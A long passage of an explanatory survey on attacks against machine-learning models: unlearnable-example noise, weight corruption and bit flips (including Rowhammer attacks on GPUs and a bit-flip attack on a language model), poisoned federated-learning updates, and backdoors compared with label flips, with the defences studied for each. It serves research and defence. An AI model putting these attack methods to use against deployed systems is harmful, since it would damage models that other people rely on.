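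Even simpler patterns can work. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) gave every image in a class the same random pattern, and accuracy fell to 10.03%. But Huang, Ma and colleagues found that a network trained on images with such patterns learns useful features during the first 15 or so passes through the data, so a trainer who stops early can avoid most of the damage.

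### Does the network learn only the pattern?

Yu and colleagues proposed that all these methods work by creating a shortcut. The network can predict the label more easily from the added pattern than from the object, so it learns the pattern and ignores the object. Clean test images don't contain the pattern, so the network can't classify them reliably.

A faint pattern can be easy to learn because its small effects add up, just as many tiny changes can together move a linear classifier's score. Suppose a random pattern adds or subtracts 8/255 at each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values. The pattern adds 3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 96 to the score of a linear detector whose weights are 1 or −1, matching the pattern's signs. If the image's own values have a typical size of 0.5, they mostly cancel and contribute about 28 in either direction.

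Yu and colleagues tested whether a linear model could predict the labels from the noise alone. It correctly labelled 100% of the training examples with error-minimising noise and 91.5% with error-generic adversarial noise, compared with 49.9% when it used clean images. Their synthetic patterns also worked, which suggests that a linear shortcut can be enough to ruin test accuracy.

Huang, Ma and colleagues added noise only to the training images of birds in CIFAR-10. The trained network misclassified most clean images of birds, but rarely mistook other classes for birds. This also supports the explanation that the network recognised birds by the added pattern, which clean images lack. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) reports the same asymmetry with a newer kind of noise.

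Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found evidence against the idea that the noise must act as a linear shortcut. Autoregressive noise, in which each value depends on its neighbours through a fixed rule, lowered test accuracy to 13.77%, although a linear model could fit only 39.58% of the noise. A small convolutional network can separate this noise by class, so a shortcut may need to be simple but not necessarily linear.

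They also found that poisoned networks do learn about the objects. They kept each network's features and trained a new final layer on 5,000 clean images. A network with random weights reached 35.97% accuracy, while features learned from error-maximising noise reached 69.99% and those from autoregressive noise reached 58.73%. These are the best results from any point during training, so they are somewhat optimistic, but that doesn't explain such large gains. Error-minimising noise fits the shortcut account better, since its features reached only 39.56% with separate noise for each image and 34.09% with one pattern per class.

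### Neural tangent generalization attacks

Yuan and Wu's neural tangent generalization attack, published in 2021, stays closer to the original bilevel problem. It relies on the neural tangent kernel, which for two inputs x and x′ is

k(x, x′) = ∇_θ f(x) · ∇_θ f(x′).

This measures how much a training step on x′ changes the network's output for x. In an extremely wide network, the kernel hardly changes during training, so a formula can predict the trained network's output. With squared loss, the average output on validation images after training for time t is

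K_VD K_DD⁻¹ (I − e^(−tK_DD)) Y,

where K_VD holds the kernel values between validation and training images, K_DD those among the training images, and Y the training labels. The attacker can differentiate this formula with respect to the training images without training a network at each step. It describes wide networks in general, so the noise should also work on networks the attacker has never seen.

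In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) conclude that the kernel attack's noise transfers well between networks but that several other methods now do more damage. In their test on CIFAR-10, a pre-trained ResNet-50 reached 55.32% test accuracy with this noise and 30.76% with error-minimising noise. Error-maximising noise did the least damage, with accuracy at 76.56%, although it had been the strongest in Yu and colleagues' tests on networks trained from scratch. Pre-training may partly explain the reversal. The kernel attack is also slow, taking 5.2 hours in one comparison where error-maximising noise took about half an hour.

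Hapuarachchi and Xiong call it the only established attack of its type that needs no knowledge of the victim's network. That seems overstated, because Fowl and colleagues' noise, also made without that knowledge, worked on several architectures.

### Imperfect restoration

*Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (Huang, Styborski and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the lowest test accuracies so far. Its method builds on CUDA, an earlier attack that blurs all the images in a class with the same random filter. A filter replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. Stronger blurring lowers test accuracy further but makes the images look worse.

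The new method blurs the images and then tries to undo the blur. For each class, it finds the filter weights α that minimise

Σ (y − αᵀη)²,

where y is an original pixel and η is the blurred patch around it. One filter can't restore every image perfectly, so the images in each class keep a distinctive trace of the process. On a measure of structural similarity where 1 means identical, the results averaged 0.775, compared with 0.561 for CUDA. Neither method limits the change with a norm.

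The table gives ResNet-18's percentage accuracy on clean test images. The "contrastive" noise was designed to disrupt self-supervised learning, in which a model first learns features without labels. The "robust" noise was designed to withstand adversarial training. The one-pixel attack changes the same pixel in every image of a class.

| Attack (Huang, Styborski and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, compression | CIFAR-10, self-supervised | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-100, adversarial training |
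|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.86 | 89.57 | 82.40 | 90.55 | 77.66 | 69.76 |
| Error-minimising | 32.53 | 89.31 | 82.12 | 88.45 | 6.32 | 43.26 |
| Robust error-minimising | 18.91 | 34.45 | 80.04 | 86.70 | 14.18 | 57.34 |
| Error-maximising | 12.45 | 85.67 | 81.10 | 75.77 | 8.18 | 42.88 |
| Contrastive | 93.59 | 88.43 | 82.21 | 73.08 | 57.46 | 48.76 |
| Synthetic patterns | 21.47 | 85.67 | 79.33 | 88.87 | 6.62 | 28.92 |
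| One pixel | 27.24 | 20.10 | 72.14 | 87.79 | 51.00 | 52.56 |
| Autoregressive | 10.95 | 72.94 | 82.83 | 86.86 | – | – |
| CUDA | 21.89 | 48.58 | 21.94 | 66.58 | 6.10 | 36.34 |
| Imperfect restoration | 10.39 | 32.21 | 29.42 | 43.24 | 1.98 | 22.10 |

With ordinary training, the restoration attack lowered accuracy almost to random guessing, which is 10% for CIFAR-10 and 1% for ImageNet-100. It beat autoregressive noise by only half a percentage point on CIFAR-10. Its larger advantage was its resistance to defences, as none in the table brought accuracy above 44%.

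The ImageNet-100 comparison isn't entirely even because, to save time, the researchers generated the error-minimising, error-maximising and contrastive noise for only a fifth of the images. Training on fewer images would lower accuracy even without the noise. The comparison also comes from a 2024 conference paper, so it doesn't include the newest competing attacks.

### Protecting faces and artwork

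People who post photographs or artwork online may want them to look normal to viewers but be useless for training. Huang, Ma and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the photographs of 50 people in a face dataset of 10,575 people. A network trained on the whole dataset recognised those 50 people in 16% of their clean photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else. Fowl and colleagues reduced the 16% to 8%.

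The protection was weaker against systems that decide whether two photographs show the same person. Such a system only has to learn useful facial features, which it could do from the unaltered photographs of the other 10,525 people. Verification became nearly useless only when the researchers altered the whole collection.

Leaving some of the training data clean also restores most of a classifier's overall accuracy. The table compares networks trained on all the CIFAR-10 images with networks trained on only the clean ones.

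| Share of images altered | Error-minimising, all images (Huang, Ma and colleagues) | Clean images only | Restoration, all images (Huang, Styborski and colleagues) | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.38 | 93.75 | 93.07 | 92.38 |
| 40% | 93.10 | 92.56 | 92.56 | 91.74 |
| 60% | 91.90 | 89.77 | 89.89 | 87.84 |
| 80% | 86.85 | 84.30 | 85.70 | 77.36 |
| 100% | 19.93 | – | 10.39 | – |

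The shortcut account suggests this is because the pattern can't help the network classify clean images, so the network still has to learn about the objects. To maximise total error, the attack therefore needs control of nearly all the training data. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024), which looks for ways to relax this requirement, contrasts it with the small share that backdoors need.

Both research groups reply that the protection still works, because the altered images add little to what the network learns from the clean ones. That is roughly true for error-minimising noise, where the altered images raised accuracy by at most 2.55 points. It is less convincing for the restoration attack, where they raised it by more than 8 points at 80%.

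### How trainers recover the accuracy

Adversarial training is an effective defence for a simple reason. Each clean image xᵢ lies within B of its altered version, so

L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) ≤ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ B of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ + δ), yᵢ),

because the maximum includes the case δ = −δᵢ, which removes the noise. A network with a low loss everywhere within B of the altered images must also have a low loss on the clean ones.

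Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 on eleven unlearnable versions of CIFAR-10. Accuracy recovered to between 84% and 87% on nine of them, close to the 87.16% that the same method reached on clean data. The other two included one-pixel changes, which are too large for the budget to cover, and accuracy on them stayed near 12%.

The defence is slow and lowers accuracy even without an attack. Fowl and colleagues cite a drop from 76.13% to 47.91% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. A data owner who perturbs the data might therefore still deter some people from training on it.

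*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) responded with noise that minimises the loss of adversarial training instead of the ordinary loss. In Huang, Styborski and colleagues' tests, this noise held an adversarially trained network to 34.45% test accuracy. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reached 87.07% against the same type of noise with a training budget of 8/255, which was large enough to cover the noise, while the other test used only 4/255. *Re-Thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (Fang, 2024) reports another attack that lowers the accuracy of adversarially trained networks by up to about 30% compared with earlier methods. The restoration attack was also tested with a budget of only 4/255, but its filters have no norm limit, so a larger budget wouldn't guarantee recovery.

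Compression is a defence that takes much less computation. Converting CIFAR-10 images to greyscale and saving them as low-quality JPEGs restored accuracy to between 72% and 83% for every attack in the table except CUDA and the restoration attack. Compression itself causes some of the remaining loss, since it lowers accuracy to 82.40% even on clean data.

Common forms of data augmentation, which alter training images at random, are less reliable. Fowl and colleagues tried blending pairs of images, swapping patches between them and cutting patches out, but accuracy never exceeded 16%. In tests by Huang, Ma and colleagues, the best augmentation against error-minimising noise reached 58.51% accuracy. Hapuarachchi and Xiong report more success with stronger changes, such as altering the colour channels.

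Sandoval-Segura and colleagues designed a defence against patterns shared by a whole class. They train a linear classifier on the altered images, then remove from every image the directions its weights use:

x_r = (I − QQᵀ)x,

where the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the classifier's weights. For CIFAR-10, this removes ten of 3,072 dimensions. Accuracy rose from 14.49% to 89.98% against class-wise error-minimising noise, but only from 7.96% to 14.74% against error-maximising noise, which differs from image to image.

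A linear classifier can also reveal altered data. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) reports that a linear network can fit only 46.53% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Hapuarachchi and Xiong could fit more than 99% of the images with error-minimising or neural tangent noise, but only 48.75% of those with autoregressive noise, about the same as for clean images.

Starting from a pre-trained network can weaken the protection without any deliberate defence, because a network that already recognises objects relies less on the noise as a shortcut. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) took a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet and trained it on CIFAR-10 images with error-minimising noise. It reached 61.82% test accuracy, compared with 84.10% when trained on clean images.

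BAIT is an attack that makes the pattern added to an image override the object in it. The attacker first trains a simulated victim network to classify images of each class with that class's pattern added. The attacker then puts the pattern for class j on images from other classes and adjusts the pattern until the network classifies them as j. This lowered a pre-trained network's accuracy to 14.40%, although on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a ResNet-50 still reached 28.02%.

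A new kind of noise can't protect images that are already online. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that the owner can't change copies others have downloaded, so the original noise has to withstand every method that trainers develop later. Lu and colleagues cite a similar criticism, that unlearnable examples give "a false sense of security".

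## Raising the error through model weights or shared training

Poisoning changes a classifier's weights by altering the victim's training data. An attacker who can write to the stored weights, or who takes part in training them, can move the decision boundary without corrupting any data.

### Overwriting the weights

The most direct attack, parameter corruption, adds a change a to the trained weights w in order to

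maximise L(w + a; D), with ‖a‖ ≤ ε_w · ‖w‖,

where L is the loss on clean data D and ε_w is the relative weight change. The problem resembles evasion within a perturbation budget, except that one change affects the answers to every input.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, used the gradient g of the loss with respect to the weights to approximate the worst change to the weights of absolute size at most ε. Under an ℓ2 limit, their attack adds ε·g/‖g‖. Under an ℓ∞ limit, it adds ε·sign(g), which is the fast gradient sign method applied to weights instead of pixels. An attacker who can alter only n weights picks the n with the largest gradients.

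Random corruption of the same size does much less damage because a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient. In a network with k weights, random corruption typically changes the loss by only about 1/√k as much, or 1/4,500 for 20 million weights, and it is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-34 after changes to all its weights.

| Change to each weight (Sun and colleagues) | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, gradient | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, gradient |
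|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 72.5% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| 0.0001 | unchanged | 62.2% | unchanged | 93.3% |
| 0.001 | unchanged | 22.2% | unchanged | 36.1% |
| 0.01 | 30.3% | 0.1% | 75.1% | 10.0% |

Changing 100 well-chosen weights by 1 each also reduced ImageNet accuracy to 0.1%, while changing 100 random weights by the same amount had no noticeable effect. As a defence, Sun and colleagues corrupted the weights in this way during training, much as adversarial training alters the inputs. The resulting networks withstood corruption better and were more accurate without it.

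Lu and colleagues used the relative limit to find out how much damage poisoning might do if it could produce any weights. A relative change of 1 cut the accuracy of their MNIST CNN from 99.13% to 12.98%. But a change that large is enough to set every weight to zero, which would give every image the same scores and leave accuracy at about 10%. The loss of about 25 percentage points at a relative change of 0.5 is therefore better evidence that the network is fragile.

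Every poisoning attack ends in some set of weights, so it can't cause more errors than the worst weights would. That limit is very high, because an attacker with unrestricted write access could shift the CNN's last-layer weights by one class, so that it labels every 3 it recognises as a 4, and likewise for the other digits. Every correct answer would become wrong, and accuracy could not exceed 0.87%. A poisoner may be unable to reach such weights, because the clean and poisoned gradients have to cancel there, which is the condition behind Gradient Canceling. Lu and colleagues show that if no mixture of examples has an average gradient of zero at a given set of weights, no training set can produce those weights, even if the attacker writes all of it.

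### Flipping single bits

An attacker may need to change only one or two bits of a stored model. A standard 32-bit number has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent and 23 for its fraction. If a weight is 0.5, flipping its last fraction bit changes it by about 0.00000006. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, and flipping the highest exponent bit gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In the 16-bit format common on graphics processors (GPUs), the same exponent flip turns 0.5 into 32,768.

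Many deployed models instead use 8-bit whole numbers, which have no exponent. Their highest bit counts for −128, so flipping it can turn 85 into −43, an example from *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

Flipping most of the bits in a classifier's weights has little effect on its accuracy, so an attacker has to find the vulnerable ones. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) flipped up to 100,000 random sign bits in image classifiers, and for many architectures accuracy did not consistently fall. Progressive bit search finds vulnerable bits by using gradients to rank bits within each layer and then across layers. *BitFlipScope* (2025) cites an experiment in which this method reduced a ResNet-18 from 69.8% accuracy to 0.1% with 13 flips. It also cites an experiment on 11 architectures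 in which between 2 and 24 flips were enough.

Galil and colleagues found a way to choose bits without any data or gradients. Flipping the sign of a weight θ changes it by −2θ. After training, the gradient is close to zero, so the rise in loss depends mainly on the curvature H of the loss with respect to that weight:

½ · H · (2θ)² = 2Hθ².

If the curvature is similar across a layer, flipping the signs of the largest weights does the most damage. The method flips the largest weights in the first ten layers. Early layers matter because every later layer processes their output. In ShuffleNetV2, whose largest weights are in its later layers, one flip chosen from the whole network removed 0.13% of the accuracy, while one chosen from the first ten layers removed 93.9%.

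The method also flips at most one weight in each convolutional filter, since two flips can cancel each other out. Suppose an edge detector has weights of 2 and −2 on neighbouring pixels that both have the value 0.5. Their contributions, 1 and −1, sum to 0. Flipping one sign changes the sum to −2 or 2, but flipping both leaves it at 0.

Flipping the signs of two weights in ResNet-50 reduced its ImageNet accuracy by 99.8%. A network that began at 76% would therefore end at about 0.15%, close to random guessing among 1,000 classes. A refined version of the method also uses the gradient from a single random input. With ten flips, 43 of 48 ImageNet classifiers lost more than 60% of their accuracy, and larger models were not clearly more resistant.

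Language models can fail in the same way. Flipping two sign bits cut the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model, from 78% to 0% on 50 mathematics problems and made it produce repetitive nonsense. Flipping exponent bits was even more damaging in these models, as one well-chosen flip reduced accuracy to 0% in all three tested.

### Reaching the memory

These experiments assume that the attacker can already write to the model's memory. Galil and colleagues list several ways to gain this access, including malware with operating-system privileges, compromised firmware, and untrusted devices that can access memory directly. Rowhammer can flip bits in the victim's memory without permission to write to it, because the attacker reads some rows so rapidly that cells in a neighbouring row leak charge.

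In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first such attack on a discrete Nvidia GPU, an A6000. They produced only eight bit flips across the four memory banks they tested, but a single flip in the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit weight lowered the accuracy of each of five image classifiers by 56% to 80%.

The attacker doesn't need physical access to the machine, but must run code on the same GPU as the victim, as cloud customers sometimes can. The attacker first looks for vulnerable cells in their own memory, then has to get the victim's weights placed there. The experiment also assumed that the GPU's memory error correction was off, which stores extra bits that can repair one flipped bit in each small block of data. It can detect but not repair two flips, and can miss three.

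Nvidia recommends error correction as the main defence, but *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) showed that it isn't sufficient. Earlier attacks spent much of their time reading decoy rows to divert the memory's built-in protection. The new attack more frequently reads the rows next to the victim's, which raised the number of bit flips from 16 per gigabyte in the 2025 attack to between 72,000 and 377,000. Across four GPU models with error correction off, these included 387 double flips and two triple flips within single blocks.

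With error correction on, an A6000 had about one unrepairable error per hour. Each made the GPU unusable until a reset, which can take up to 20 minutes in the cloud. Lin and colleagues also used such errors to gain system privileges. A crash makes the classifier unavailable without changing its error rate, but an attacker with full system privileges could overwrite any weight.

Since only a few bits are critical, a defender can protect them by storing several copies or using a stronger error-correcting code. Galil and colleagues used their ranking to choose which weights to protect, then attacked with up to ten flips found by progressive bit search. Protecting 1% of the weights cut the average accuracy loss from 88.87% to zero on ResNet-18 and from 82.30% to 0.21% on a vision transformer, but MobileNet-V2 still lost 44.30%. Another proposed defence stores every weight multiplied by a constant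 c and divides by c before use, which shrinks any error added to the stored value. This does nothing against a sign flip, because −cθ/c is still −θ.

### Malicious updates in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train one model while keeping their data private. In each round, a server sends the current weights to some of the devices, called clients. Each client trains on its own data and returns an update, the change in its weights. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the shared model. Google's Gboard keyboard uses this method to predict the next word.

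An attacker who controls a client can corrupt its data or send a made-up update. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) explains that made-up updates are the stronger attack because they need not match anything ordinary training would produce.

Suppose eight honest clients want to raise a weight by 0.03, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.17, an average of 0.10. Two malicious clients each send −100, which drags the plain average down to −19.9. The server can limit the damage with robust averaging:

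- **Median.** The server takes the middle value for each weight, or the average of the middle two. Here that is 0.085.
- **Trimmed mean.** The server discards the m highest and m lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. With m = 2, it discards both malicious values along with 0.14 and 0.17, and the result is 0.082.

Both results are close to 0.10 but too low, even though the trimmed mean discarded the malicious values. An attacker can cause a small error like this in every weight and every round, always in the direction that raises the loss. The more the honest clients disagree, the larger these errors can be.

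Other rules apply to whole updates. Norm bounding shrinks any update longer than a fixed limit, and Multi-Krum keeps the updates that lie close to many others. These rules shrink or discard extreme updates, so attackers send less conspicuous ones. The "Little Is Enough" attack shifts each weight in the average honest update by a small multiple of the honest clients' standard deviation. In the example, a downward shift of one standard deviation gives 0.06, which is less extreme than the honest value of 0.03.

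Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, designed a stronger attack that can adapt to any averaging rule:

1. Start from the current shared model and train it on honest data from the compromised devices, moving up the loss instead of down.
2. Take the resulting change in weights as the malicious update, and scale it to the average length of the honest updates.
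3. Simulate the server's rule with the update multiplied by various factors, and keep the factor that moves the result furthest from the honest average.

### How many devices an attacker can control

Earlier studies of these attacks and defences generally assumed the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of clients, and several argued that a single malicious client could stop plain averaging from producing a usable model. Shejwalkar and colleagues objected that Gboard has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% would mean taking over 250 million phones. They consider 0.01% a realistic upper limit for attackers who send made-up updates, because those attackers must break into each device and remain undetected. For attackers who only corrupt a device's data, they set the limit at 0.1%.

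At those shares, they found that even plain averaging kept most of its accuracy. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters, and Purchase contains shopping records.

| Dataset, plain averaging (Shejwalkar and colleagues) | No attack | Corrupted data, 0.1% of clients | Made-up updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

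The FEMNIST figures are uncertain because elsewhere in the paper the losses are about 5 points for corrupted data and 2 points for made-up updates.

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the small losses to sampling. If the attacker controls 0.01% of clients and the server picks 50 per round, only about one round in 200 includes a compromised device. But they note that real systems may pick up to 5,000 clients per round, in which case about 39% of rounds would include a compromised device.

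Their measure of accuracy also makes plain averaging look safer than it is. They report the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training, yet they say that a single made-up update stops further learning under plain averaging. The last column may therefore mostly reflect how far training had gone before the server first picked a compromised device. A real system would keep that accuracy only if its operator noticed the failure and restored an earlier copy of the model.

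The evidence for robust averaging is stronger. Even with 1% of clients compromised, the attacks lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in most settings. Norm bounding did about as well as more complicated rules and takes only a constant factor more computation than plain averaging. In a test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients compromised, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum were unaffected, and norm bounding lost less than 5 points of accuracy. A small loss could still matter, since an operator who has never seen the model reach 85% accuracy may accept 82% as the best it can do.

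These results concern systems with thousands of clients or more. When up to 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals, train a model together, one compromised member is at least 1% of the total. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that corrupted data had no effect in this setting, but they did not test made-up updates because they thought an attacker was unlikely to control a bank's systems for long enough.

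Researchers still disagree about how many devices an attacker could realistically control. Some attacks avoid breaking into devices by registering fake clients, but those have to pass the server's identity checks. *XFED* (2026) instead proposes infecting real devices with malware. Each infected device prepares its own malicious update using only the information on that device, without communicating with the others. The paper cites real cases of silent malware as evidence that an attacker could reach a significant proportion of clients this way. Removing the need for coordination makes the attack easier to run, but controlling 20% of a very large system would still mean infecting an enormous number of devices.

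### When poisoned data can match a malicious update

Made-up updates would be a minor concern if attackers could rarely break into devices and corrupted data could never do the same damage. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that in some systems it can. ("Byzantine" is the usual term for participants who may send anything.) They studied personalised federated learning, in which each user n has a model θ_n as well as the shared model ρ. Training minimises

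Σ L_n(θ_n; D_n) + λ Σ ‖ρ − θ_n‖²,

where D_n is the user's data and the second sum keeps the personal models close to the shared one.

The theorem concerns attackers whose malicious updates converge to a fixed value. If such an attack can bring the shared model to some target, then a poisoned dataset can bring it as close to that target as the attacker likes, and the reverse also holds. The proof replaces the malicious updates with a fixed personal model that would produce the same final update. The attacker then labels many inputs with that model's outputs. Because the system is designed to learn any user's preferred model from enough data, it learns the attacker's model.

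For instance, suppose each model is a single number, and nine honest users have enough data to keep theirs at 0. The squared penalty makes ρ the average of the ten personal models, so an attacker who wants ρ = 1 needs a personal model of 10, and can get it by supplying plenty of data that fits 10. If the penalty uses the unsquared distance ‖ρ − θ_n‖, ρ becomes the median and stays at 0. In experiments, Farhadkhani and colleagues found that a smoothed version of the unsquared penalty protected against their attack.

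The theorem requires convex losses and puts no limit on how much data the attacker may supply. The lack of a limit helps reconcile it with the finding of Shejwalkar and colleagues that capping each client's data is an effective defence against poisoning. Neural networks don't meet the convexity condition, and some updates may be impossible to produce from valid data. For example, the gradient of max(x, y) with respect to x is 0 or 1 whatever the data, while a made-up update can contain any number. The attack by Bouaziz and colleagues, which searches for images whose gradients imitate a harmful one, faces the same restriction.

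## Moving the inputs and moving the boundary compared

Attacks on training data, stored weights and shared updates all raise the error rate by moving the decision boundary, whereas evasion moves the inputs and leaves the boundary where it is. With only one feature, it is easy to calculate how much moving each by the same distance raises the error rate.

### One distance, two attacks

Suppose each input is a single number and the two classes are equally common. Both classes are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the lower class with mean −1.5 and the upper class with mean 1.5. The classifier puts its boundary at 0, so it misclassifies any lower-class input more than 1.5 standard deviations above the class mean, which happens 6.7% of the time. By symmetry, the upper class has the same error rate.

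An attacker who can move every test input by a distance s pushes the lower class up and the upper class down. Both classes then have an error rate of Φ(s − 1.5), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below z. If the attacker instead moves the boundary up by s, errors rise to the same level in the upper class but fall in the lower class. The total error rate is the average of the two:

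½Φ(s − 1.5) + ½Φ(−s − 1.5).

| Distance moved | Error after moving every input | Error after moving the boundary | Upper class only | Lower class only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 0.1 | 8.1% | 6.8% | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.7% | 30.9% | 0.6% |
| 1.5 | 50.0% | 25.1% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 93.3% | 46.7% | 93.3% | 0.0% |

The proportional difference is largest for small distances. Moving every input by 0.1 adds 1.4 percentage points of error, while moving the boundary by 0.1 adds only 0.1 points. At 0 the two classes are equally common, so a slight shift of the boundary corrects almost as many inputs as it misclassifies. An attacker who moves the inputs can choose a direction for each one and so avoid correcting any that are already misclassified.

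Moving the inputs further brings the error close to 100%, reaching 99.4% at a distance of 4. Moving the boundary far above both classes makes the classifier label everything "lower", which is wrong only half the time. To exceed 50% by a large margin, the attacker must swap the labels on the two sides of the boundary. With the boundary at 0, this raises the error from 6.7% to 93.3%.

The defender's options also differ. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) proves that, for two normal classes like these, no classifier does better against moved inputs than one with its boundary midway between the means, as long as each input moves less than half the distance between them. So the 15.9% and 30.9% in the table are the lowest error rates any defence could achieve. Once inputs can move 1.5 or more, the attacker can make the two classes coincide, and the defender can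 do no better than give every input the same answer, with 50% error. Biggio and Roli similarly say of real systems that if an attacker can give an input the same features as training examples from another class, no learning algorithm can tell them apart, and the defender needs better features. A displaced boundary is easier to repair, because retraining on clean data returns it to 0.

### Moving the boundary with 3% poison

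A poisoner can't set the boundary directly and has to predict how training will respond, which is what makes poisoning a bilevel problem. The prediction is easy for a classifier that puts its boundary midway between the average training inputs of the two classes. Suppose it has 5,000 clean examples of each class, and the attacker adds 300 points at a single value x, all labelled "lower". The lower-class average becomes

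(5,000 × (−1.5) + 300x) / 5,300,

and the boundary moves half as far as the average does, by about 0.028 for every unit between −1.5 and x.

Poison at x = 6 moves the boundary by 0.21 and raises the error to 7.1%. Poison at x = 50 moves it by 1.46 and raises the error to 24.2%. An attacker who instead moved every test input by those distances would cause 9.9% and 48.3% error. If the poison has to look like an ordinary upper-class input, such as x = 3, the error rises only to 6.8%. Limiting extreme values would therefore prevent most of the damage in this example.

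Slightly more extreme poison can swap the labels. The lower-class average reaches 1.5 when the poison is at x = 51.5, and beyond that it exceeds the upper-class average. Moving the poison from 51 to 52 raises the error from 24.8% to 74.7%. Moving it further helps the defender. At x = 100 the error is down to 54.2%, because the boundary has kept moving upwards and the classifier now labels nearly everything "upper".

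The attacker does better by splitting the poisoned points, with 150 at 51 labelled "lower" and 150 at −51 labelled "upper". The boundary stays at 0, but the classifier swaps the labels it assigns on each side, and the error rises to 93.3%. The same split at 49 and −49 has no effect. The worst-case attack that Suya and colleagues derived for the hinge loss has the same form but different thresholds.

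A classifier that used medians instead of averages would resist both plans. However large x is, 300 poisoned points move the lower-class median by less than 0.08, and the error stays at 6.7%. Using medians doesn't prevent evasion, because the boundary is still near 0 and test inputs can still cross it. A defence against evasion may also do little against poisoning. *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of attacks on classifiers for networks of connected devices, found that adversarial training did not consistently reduce the damage from flipped labels.

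### The two attacks side by side

The table compares evasion with indiscriminate poisoning. The defences come mainly from the taxonomy by NIST (2025).

| | Moving inputs | Moving the boundary with poison |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Test inputs | Training data, and through them the classifier |
| When | After training, for each input | Before or during training, with effects on all later inputs |
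| Budget | The largest change to an input, such as 8/255 per pixel | The amount of poison, such as 3%, and the values it may take |
| Objective | A wrong class for the altered input | The most errors on unaltered inputs |
| Can the attacker treat inputs separately? | Yes, unless they share a budget | No, because every input faces the same classifier |
| Who bears the harm | People who rely on the answers to the altered inputs | Everyone who uses the classifier |
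| Measure of success | Error under attack, or the size of the smallest successful change | The rise in error on clean test data |
| Main defences | Adversarial training, randomised smoothing, formal verification | Data sanitisation, robust training, voting among models |

Formal verification means proving mathematically that no change within the budget can alter an answer. NIST considers it promising but notes that it takes too much computation for large networks and supports only some of the operations that networks use. One early sanitisation method tests each training example by adding it to the training set, and rejects it if accuracy falls. This method needs trustworthy data to measure accuracy, and it may accept an example that does little harm alone, even if many similar examples would do a lot.

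### What overall accuracy reveals and hides

NIST describes availability poisoning as "usually detectable" by monitoring standard measures such as accuracy, because it degrades them so much. An attacker who wants to maximise total error can't hide the damage from a developer who measures total error on clean data and knows what the result should be. Evasion, by contrast, leaves the classifier unchanged, so it can't affect accuracy on clean inputs.

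In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) compared random label flips with backdoors. They trained three standard classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits or clothing and tested them on 2,000 clean images. For the flips, they gave 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images a random wrong label. For the backdoor, they put a small white square in the corner of the same shares of images and labelled them all as class 0. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost. Backdoor success is the share of test images from other classes that the model assigned to class 0 once they had the square.

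| Model and images (Khan and Abusaqer) | Accuracy before attack | Lost, 5% flips | Lost, 10% flips | Lost, 20% flips | Lost, 20% backdoor | Backdoor success at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 90.05% | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 | 0.25 | 98.8% |
| Linear SVM, digits | 84.00% | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 | 1.15 | 99.6% |
| Random forest, digits | 94.75% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 100% |
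| Logistic regression, clothing | 82.95% | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 | 0.95 | 98.7% |
| Linear SVM, clothing | 76.65% | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 | 3.30 | 99.4% |
| Random forest, clothing | 84.55% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 100% |

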